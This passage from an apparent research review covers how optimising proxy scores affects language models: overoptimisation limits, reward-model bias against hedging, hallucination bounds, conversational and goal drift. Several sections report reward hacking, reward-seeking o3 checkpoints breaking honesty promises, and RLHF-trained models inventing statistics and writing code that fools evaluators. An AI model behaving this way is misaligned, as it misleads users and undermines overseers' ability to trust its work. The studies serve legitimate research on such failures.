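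Adding comparisons raises the limit on the gain slowly. If 1% of responses suit a prompt, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 37%.

To test the rule, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted very slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. With the two larger proxies and clean labels, the evidence favoured √(log M). Overall, the experiments support slow, roughly logarithmic growth more firmly than they support √(log M) specifically.

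The theory is less informative about harm. In the construction behind the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold value given the data, so its average error is zero under any policy that uses only those data. Optimising past the limit then wastes effort but doesn't make the outputs worse. Explaining a fall in gold value still requires a proxy whose covariance with the target turns negative. The rule is best read as a guide to when further pressure stops helping. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and the researchers leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

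### Weights, samples and prompts

Developers can apply optimisation pressure by training a model's weights, selecting among its samples, or rewriting its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these three methods.

Changing the weights offers the most freedom. Training can turn an output that the model would almost never have produced into its usual answer.

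Best-of-n can only return a sample from the starting model. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 draws, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each draw, 1,000 draws will include it about 0.1% of the time.

Prompts have no comparable limit. A word cap restricts which prompts a developer can write, but one line can change a model's behaviour completely, and a long addition may change nothing.

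Selection can be unsafe even when the KL divergence is low. In the earlier example with supported, hedged and detached answers, 10 draws already lower the expected target, because 40% of the selected answers are detached. The KL divergence is 0.94, which is below the bound of 1.4 because many of the draws tie. More generally, Wahi points out that distance alone can't rank the three methods by their vulnerability. Vulnerability depends on whether a method can reach the outputs that the scorer gets wrong.

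Wahi also reports on a production system that identified defects and explained its reasoning. An automatic prompt rewrite got the system to use the vocabulary that a judge preferred. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision of the system's defect identification did not change.

This is an example of a score that depends more on wording than on substance, which is the first step in the testable version of the drift claim. It isn't overoptimisation in the strict sense, because the measured target stayed level. It is also only one uncontrolled case, and precision measures only part of what people want from such a system. For example, the rewrite might have made the explanations clearer to human readers.

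One advantage of prompts is that people can read them. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* to find out what a flawed score encourages. One language model attempts a set of tasks, and a stronger one reads the attempts and their scores and proposes a better system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). The method keeps prompts that raise the score and repeats.

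Researchers built three tasks with known flaws. In one, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list every reason its links might be invalid. The grader read these criticisms too, so admitting a weakness could lower the score. For a chain from "deep" to "nowhere", the model admitted in an honest answer that "down nowhere" isn't a standard phrase. In a dishonest answer, it offered "nowhere in" and said that both links met the requirements. The other tasks rewarded the model for following hints to wrong answers, and for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI.

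Optimised prompts that caused frequent exploitation usually described the exploit in plain words. Models that learned the same exploits through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning. Deleting the instructions that described the exploit from the prompts lowered the proxy score and raised the true score.

The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without writing any reasoning. In most runs, they also told the optimiser to look for exploits, and the model that cleaned up the prompts was told which exploit to remove. Even so, a developer could use prompt optimisation to inspect a score before training on it. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts at the tasks as prompt optimisation did.

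### What training instils

Two policies can have the same proxy and gold scores for different reasons. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the intended task. Their behaviour differs only when the grader rewards something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they fine-tune two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set states that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reverses the two. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows whose preferences the model follows. The researchers avoid stating the preferences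 in the prompt because a capable model may recognise a test and choose the answer that looks best.

One experiment compared saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. One copy of each version had learned that the grader rewards completing the task, and another that it rewards honesty. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. For an early version, the copy that had learned that completion is rewarded broke the promise 40% of the time and the other copy 24%, a gap of 16 points. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points.

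The gap could also widen because later versions absorb the documents better. To check this, the researchers set different authorities against each other over harmless coding preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Their choices between two authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. This makes better absorption an unlikely explanation, although the strength of the trend varied between tests.

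Similarly, training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to exploit its tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this result. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The o3 result may therefore depend on the model, the tasks or the amount of training.

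Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. In the idealised policy of the covariance identity, a trait spreads at a rate equal to its covariance with the score.

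Varied training tasks may encourage reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader rewards and aims for that. This strategy can earn reward in all environments, while a trick that works in only one earns nothing in the others. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy mathematical model, where enough task variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. If real models behave the same way, developers face a trade-off, because adding more varied tasks is also the standard way to stop a model from learning a narrow shortcut.

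## Next-word prediction and unsupported detail

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the log-likelihood score with its sign reversed:

L(π) = E[ −Σₜ log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ],

averaged over texts from the training distribution p. This equals a constant plus the KL divergence D(p ‖ π), so the loss is lowest when the model produces each text exactly as often as the training distribution does.

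### What cross-entropy rewards

A model gets a low loss by giving high probability to the text that came next in the training data. That text often depends on the context. If a document puts a meeting on Tuesday and mentions the day again later, a model that doesn't use the first mention will predict the second one badly. Cross-entropy therefore rewards using the context as well as writing fluently. But it is a flawed proxy when likely text differs from a good answer. For example, a popular misconception is a likely continuation, and "I don't know" is likely only where people tend to write it.

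Suppose a model has to continue an obituary after the words "She was born on", with no information about the woman. In obituaries, a date comes next. If all dates are equally common, the model minimises its expected loss by giving each one a probability of 1/365, which makes the loss log 365, or about 5.9. Shifting probability to "a date I don't know" would raise the loss, because that phrase doesn't appear in obituaries. Sampling from the model therefore produces a specific date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

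Grammar is easier to learn than facts such as birthdays because each example of a grammatical rule helps a model predict others. A model that learns to write "she was" instead of "she were" lowers its loss on many sentences, including ones it has never seen. One woman's birthday gives no information about another's, so learning it helps only where her birthday comes up again.

### Judging and generating

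In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) turn this contrast into a theorem. (In the other half of the paper, they argue that benchmarks reward guessing, which concerns later stages.) They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to E.

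They then set a separate test, which is to judge whether a text is valid. Half of the test items come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Call the share of wrong judgements err_iiv, for "is it valid". Then

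err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the gap between π(T) and p(T), where T is the set of texts above the threshold. The proof treats the two kinds of wrong judgement separately:

- Some errors lie above the threshold, so the classifier accepts them. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- Some valid texts lie below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them. If B is the set of all texts below the threshold, these make up p(B)/2 of the test. The model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of that can go to valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each. The rest goes to errors.

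A single unknown birthday has one valid date and 364 errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and gets half of the test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. With one right and one wrong answer, it equals 1, which makes the bound useless.

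The δ term matters more. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound permits this because the model gives probability 1 to a reply that is rare in the training text, which makes δ close to 1. But the training loss rules this model out. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s and rescale so that the total is still 1. The derivative of the loss at s = 1 is π(T) − p(T), which is δ up to its sign. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training a model flexible enough to make that change should leave δ small.

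### Facts that appear once

The theorem doesn't give an error rate until we know how hard the judging task is. For facts with no pattern, Kalai and colleagues work this out. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random independently of all the others, and that the N training examples and the later questions come from the same distribution. Some training examples may abstain. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

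err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 are of species that appear only once in the notebook, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of later birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays never appeared, and a calibrated model that answers those questions is guessing.

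The unavoidable errors fall on facts that the data never mentioned, so the bound would hold even if a model memorised every fact that appears once. The singleton rate is calculated over statements rather than people. If eight people's birthdays appear ten times each and another 20 people's appear once each, the rate is 20%, because 20 of the 100 statements are singletons, even though 20 of the 28 people have a birthday that appears only once.

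The correction terms become negligible only with a lot of training data. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate for birthdays is 7.7% at a million training examples and 18.0% at 100 million. The bound is also close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues show how to efficiently build a calibrated model whose error rate at 100 million examples would be at most about 20.1%.

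Real text breaks these assumptions. It contains false statements and many ways of writing the same fact, and Kalai and colleagues expect both to raise the error rate. But many real facts are partly predictable (a person's name is some evidence of their birthplace), which should lower it. Kalai and colleagues report that a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

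The bound sets a minimum error rate, so a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. National capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear many times, in catalogues, reference lists and CVs, yet language models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be poorly suited to storing such facts. Their clearest example of a poor fit is spelling. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the letters and correctly counted one.

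### Invention without overconfidence

Optimising a proxy does not always make a model confident. Training with cross-entropy pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, so a model with no information about a person's birthday should spread its probability over the whole year. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Pretraining therefore explains invented detail much better than it explains overconfidence.

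Pretraining can produce an assured tone even when the model's probabilities aren't overconfident. Obituaries give dates without hedging, so a model that imitates them will too, even when it assigns the chosen date a probability of only 0.3%. Repeating the question can reveal this uncertainty. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn. DeepSeek-V3 had also been through later training stages, so the example doesn't show which stage caused the varied guesses.

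Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never invent anything. It would have a large δ, because it would abstain far more often than the training text does. Calibration here means matching the training text, so a model that abstains can still have accurate confidence in the answers it does give. To stop the model inventing answers, later training has to move it away from the text distribution, which the theorem allows.

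The theorem covers facts that a model recalls or guesses without a document to consult, so it doesn't imply that a model will ignore a source containing the answer. To explain that behaviour, we need to look at what happens when the context includes text the model wrote itself.

### Errors that enter the context

During pretraining, the context is text from the training data. During generation, it also includes the model's own earlier tokens, with nothing to distinguish a guess from a fact. After "No, 9677 is not prime", the likely continuation is a factorisation, because people justify such statements by giving one.

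In an early study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, before showing any working, and answered only 17% of the questions correctly. It then supported its wrong answers with false claims, such as that 13 × 745 = 9677 (it is 9685). When the researchers presented each false claim to the same model in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%. So the models often contained the information needed to avoid these false claims.

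The correct answer to these checks was generally "no", so a model inclined to say no would look better at catching its errors than it was. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the wrong answers, but GPT-4 still produced a snowballed claim in about 95% of its remaining failures. Zhang and colleagues attribute snowballing to training on continuations that are consistent with their context. This explanation is plausible, but they did not compare models with different training.

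A second early study, *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024), examined the order of errors within a text. The researchers had LLaMA 2 70B write 500 short biographies and checked each fact. For every possible split point in a text, they averaged the share of facts before it that were correct and the share after it that were wrong. The highest of these averages was the text's "semantic drift" score. The mean score was 0.78, and GPT-4 and smaller versions of LLaMA 2 scored about the same.

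The score can make the drift look stronger than it is because it uses the best split. A text of 40 facts that alternate between right and wrong would score 0.76 if the split could fall after the first fact. Shuffling the facts gave better evidence, showing a significant correct-then-wrong order in more than 40% of the biographies. That order doesn't show that early errors cause later ones, since a biography may begin with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones. Whatever the cause, cutting each text at its drift point would have raised the share of correct facts from 45% to 82%, but it would also have removed more than half of the correct facts.

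In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the strongest test of whether a model's errors lead to further errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If every step succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of t correct steps in a row would be pᵗ, so a model with 99% accuracy per step would have an even chance of getting about 69 steps in a row right. The best model they tested for this, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on.

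Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of errors from the effect of length by rewriting the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were less affected by length, but errors in the history still made even models with over 200 billion parameters less accurate.

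The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect at all, even after a history of only wrong answers. Reinforcement learning had trained those models to reason, so one explanation is that it replaced the habit of continuing the text with an orientation towards getting the task right. A simple account of proxies and drift would predict the opposite. But the reasoning models also didn't see their earlier reasoning or refer back to their old answers, and removing the history helped models without reasoning too. The comparison therefore suggests that the training objective plays a role, but doesn't isolate its effect. The task also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter, to which the model only had to add 1 each turn, stayed reliable where the running total did not.

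### Conversations

In a real conversation, people often leave out details at first. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and revealing at most one per turn. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and only the last piece mentions that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before seeing that piece will give three hours, but the correct answer is five.

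Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given all at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message preserved 95% of performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. Across repeated runs of the same instruction, the 90th-percentile score fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably.

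Laban and Hayashi identify four likely causes: models answer before they have enough information, rely too heavily on their own earlier attempts, neglect the middle turns, and write long replies that introduce extra assumptions. One of their side experiments suggests that the conversation itself hurts performance. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message, but 76.6 when a final message repeated the same pieces after a conversation. Unlike in the running-total task, reasoning didn't prevent the decline. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions.

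Newer models still lose performance, though less of it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured drops ranging from 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Qwen3-14B. They then replayed the conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged." This raised the average score by 2.7 points, roughly a seventh of the average drop, which suggests that the model's own words were not the main problem.

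That average combines large gains and large losses. On the tasks with a right or wrong outcome, the replacement turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. It helped a lot when the model had to call software functions but hurt when the model had to write code, presumably because earlier drafts of code are useful. Some of the new successes may be luck, since the model generated a new final answer each time. But on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, using the neutral history did much better than regenerating the answer with the original history. This suggests that models' own earlier replies do cause some of their failures, but that deleting every reply is too indiscriminate a fix.

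Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the loss in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute it to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not to a lack of capability. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that when models can search documents, some systems fail as soon as the question becomes a series of clues, while others find the right evidence but fail to use it. The second failure is drift from context in the strict sense. At least one model in that study kept nearly all of its single-turn performance, so the loss isn't inevitable.

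Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off as a conversation continues. At each turn they measured the KL divergence between a small open model and GPT-4.1, which they used as a stand-in for behaviour that stays on goal. The divergence fluctuated around a stable level, and reminding the model of the user's goal lowered that level, for example from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA 3.1 8B.

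They infer a restoring force because high divergence at one turn tended to precede a fall at the next, with a correlation stronger than −0.7. But independent noise around a constant level would produce a correlation of about −0.71 without any such force. A simpler explanation that fits the data is that the two models differ by a roughly constant amount. The conversations lasted around ten turns or fewer, so the study is decent evidence against runaway drift over a few turns but little evidence about long conversations.

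### Agents with a goal

Agents work for much longer, often with no user to correct them. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in the system prompt, then pressured them to pursue competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context.

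*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested this tendency more directly, in a simulation where agents trade stocks to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent agents mostly resisted pressure to drift, but they often drifted when they took over a history in which a weaker agent had already done so. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the bad history came from another model. It suggests that testing an agent only from a clean start will overstate how well it keeps to its goal.

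Of these behaviours, only the invention of arbitrary facts has a proof connecting it to next-word prediction. The objective could also contribute to the others, since pretraining rewards continuing the pattern in the context, but the evidence is less direct. For self-conditioning, it comes from comparing models with and without reasoning, which differ in more than their training. The studies of conversations and goal drift vary the context and do not compare otherwise identical models trained on different objectives, so they show that history affects behaviour but not that a particular training objective causes this.

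### Variable or systematic errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found that when models reason at length, their errors tend to differ from one attempt to the next. If a proxy pulls a model towards one kind of wrong answer, repeated attempts should instead tend to go wrong in the same way. The paper splits a model's error into bias², which measures how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ between attempts. It defines error-incoherence as variance's share of the total error.

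On a question with two options, with error measured by squared distance, a model that answers correctly 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that is right 10% of the time has 0.1. A majority vote over many attempts would fix the first model and make the second one worse. This "incoherence" is between attempts, not within a text, so each answer can still be fluent and assured. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects to the term because this use departs from the word's ordinary meaning.

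The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and safety evaluations, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question and found that longer ones were about as accurate but more variable. Model size had no consistent effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models varied less on easy questions and more on the hardest, though the latter result was less clear.

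The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer attempts may vary more because of how arguments work, whatever model writes them. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can support more. Longer attempts would then vary more even if a person wrote them. This objection doesn't refute the correlation between length and variation, but it makes the correlation weaker evidence that long reasoning makes a model less coherent. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism.

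Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This offers only limited reassurance about proxy objectives, because they chose tasks with clear correct answers and believe that the training objectives were not meaningfully misspecified for those tasks. Where an objective does reward the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models become more capable, because better training removes other errors but not that bias.

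## Training on approval and the reward for assured wording

Human approval is one possible source of such a bias, because raters judge an answer partly by how it reads.

### From comparisons to a reward

In RLHF, a rater compares two answers, y and y′, to a prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, assumes that each answer has a score r and that the rater picks y with probability

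P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

An answer that leads by 1 point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 points wins 88%. Developers train the reward model by minimising

−E[ log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) ],

where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. They then adjust the policy π to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/b) · D(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the KL penalty. The exact solution is the policy π_b from the covariance identity, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(b · r) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

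In these formulas, r depends on the whole prompt, including any attached document. But the reward model can learn to use the document only if the raters' choices depend on it. Suppose raters compare two answers about a contract, one plainly worded and supported by the text, the other assured and unsupported. Of the raters, 30% check the contract and choose the supported answer. The other 70% judge by the wording, and 80% of those choose the assured answer, so it wins 56% of the comparisons.

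A reward model fitted to these choices scores the assured answer higher by log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. At b = 10, training multiplies the odds of the assured answer against the supported one by about 11. A policy that used to write ten supported answers for every assured one now writes slightly more assured answers than supported ones. A narrow majority among raters can therefore have a large effect on the policy. If more than 37.5% of the raters had checked the contract, most would have chosen the supported answer, and training would have favoured it.

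### How raters and reward models treat hedging

In an early study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, with answers worded in different ways. The model scored plain statements 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") 0.82 and hedged ones ("I think it's") −1.86.

The researchers also looked at the human choices in the datasets used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So the raters disliked hedging but weren't drawn to emphasis. The dislike was fairly mild, since hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. If the reward model's averages are read as Bradley–Terry scores, they imply that a plain statement would beat a hedged one more than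 99% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the datasets contain whole answers and the test used short phrases, but they suggest that the reward model exaggerated the raters' preference.

A model can sound sure without writing "I'm certain." Zhou and colleagues showed people the openings of answers to obscure trivia questions. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer themselves about 90% of the time. Training that only removes hedges will therefore make readers trust the answers more.

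In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of better and worse answers from a test set for reward models and added a random confidence score to each answer, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). Given two copies of the same answer, reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether that answer was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse answer a high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores.

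Leng and colleagues proposed two fixes. One retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − Δ) · (s − 0.5),

where r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, Δ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above the average gains 0.8 by stating 90% confidence, and one that scores 1 point below loses 0.8.

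On a set of school mathematics problems, the first fix lowered the expected calibration error of Llama 3 8B by 6.44 points compared with ordinary RLHF and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. But neither fix uses the correct answers. The model learns to state high confidence when the reward model or the raters score an answer highly, so it may still be overconfident about wrong answers that score highly. Scoring rules that compare stated confidence with correctness avoid this problem.

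Newer reward models still penalise hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *One Bias After Another*, including the one from Zhou's study and the leader of a major benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. A sensible reward model would rank direct correct answers first, then hedged correct ones, hedged wrong ones and direct wrong ones. It would penalise hedging a correct answer slightly because the reader learns less from it. All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, their accuracy at picking the correct one fell by 22.6% on average.

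Fein and colleagues greatly reduced this bias by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. This suggests that the penalty is mostly a reaction to wording that the model doesn't need for judging quality. But several newer reward models that were trained not to favour long answers now sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a related problem, in which correcting one bias redirects the optimisation pressure towards another.

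### AI judges and invented citations

Developers also use language models as judges to compare systems and produce training data. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, gave answers lower scores for expressing uncertainty.

Tone has less effect on more recent judges. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave three models pairs of answers to factual questions. In one test, the wrong answer used phrases like "it is definitively established" while the correct one hedged. In another, the wrong answer included invented citations and scholarly jargon while the correct one was plain. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

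| Judge | Assertive wrong answer | Wrong answer with invented citations | Same, after a warning about such citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Gemma's accuracy was about the same as chance when it judged answers with invented citations. Like the invented quotation in the answer about Betty, a citation seems to connect an answer to something outside it, but it isn't evidence unless someone checks it. Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the judges' mistakes. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to review its own wrong verdicts for bias, it typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, yet still called the verdict unbiased. Warning the judge before it gave a verdict worked better than asking it to review the verdict afterwards.

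AI judges often prefer answers that contain some kinds of caveat. *JudgeProfile* (2026) measured how well various attributes predict which answer a judge prefers. More assertive answers won about 65% of the time, as did answers with more qualifications, and those that acknowledged their limitations won 58.5%. These are correlations, and qualified answers may win because they are also more detailed. Even so, a careful qualification seems to affect a judge differently from "I'm not entirely sure".

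### What hedges tell the reader

One defence of the raters is that hedges often carry little information. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones contained a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still have been misled 40.2% of the time.

The hedges were no better at marking missing context. The models attempted 471 answers to prompts that didn't specify whom or what the question was about, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. The models stated an assumption about the missing detail, or pointed out that it was missing, in only 27 of the 471. The study measured finished models, so it doesn't show which training stage produced this behaviour.

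Well-placed hedges can help people reject an AI's mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a user study in which researchers first added hedges only where the AI was wrong. Acceptance of its wrong suggestions fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct ones. They then let the system decide when to hedge, and 69% of its hedges fell on errors. Where it hedged a correct suggestion, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Raters who have seen many misplaced hedges have some reason to dislike them, but training with a reward that penalises all hedges also removes the useful ones.

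### More approval with little more accuracy

A biased reward model alone doesn't show that training misleads people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it against one of two reward models. The general one was trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The task-specific one was trained on judgements of similar arguments by people who had no time limit.

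In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. Its reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs, without telling them which model had produced each one. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

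| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong doesn't explain the rise. Less effort from the evaluators doesn't explain it either, because the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

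After RLHF, the model's wrong answers were more coherent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Before RLHF, it sometimes argued for answer A and ended up defending answer B, which was easy to catch. In one answer about open-access journals, the trained model made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

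To separate the effect of the reward from that of reinforcement learning itself, Wen and colleagues ran a control that rewarded correctness, using the right answer for questions and the complete set of tests for programs. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. Evaluators became better calibrated on programs, but on questions they often chose "unsure" because this reward did not encourage good explanations. The control supports the view that the flawed reward caused most of the damage.

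The experiment is less clear evidence that the model learned to ignore its source. The paper's list of training inputs includes the question and the answer options but not the passage, although some of the model's arguments quote it. If the model and the reward model saw little of the passage, training couldn't reward faithfulness to it. The result would then show only how a model learns to argue persuasively without its source. The programming result doesn't have this problem.

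### Visual errors that people struggle to detect

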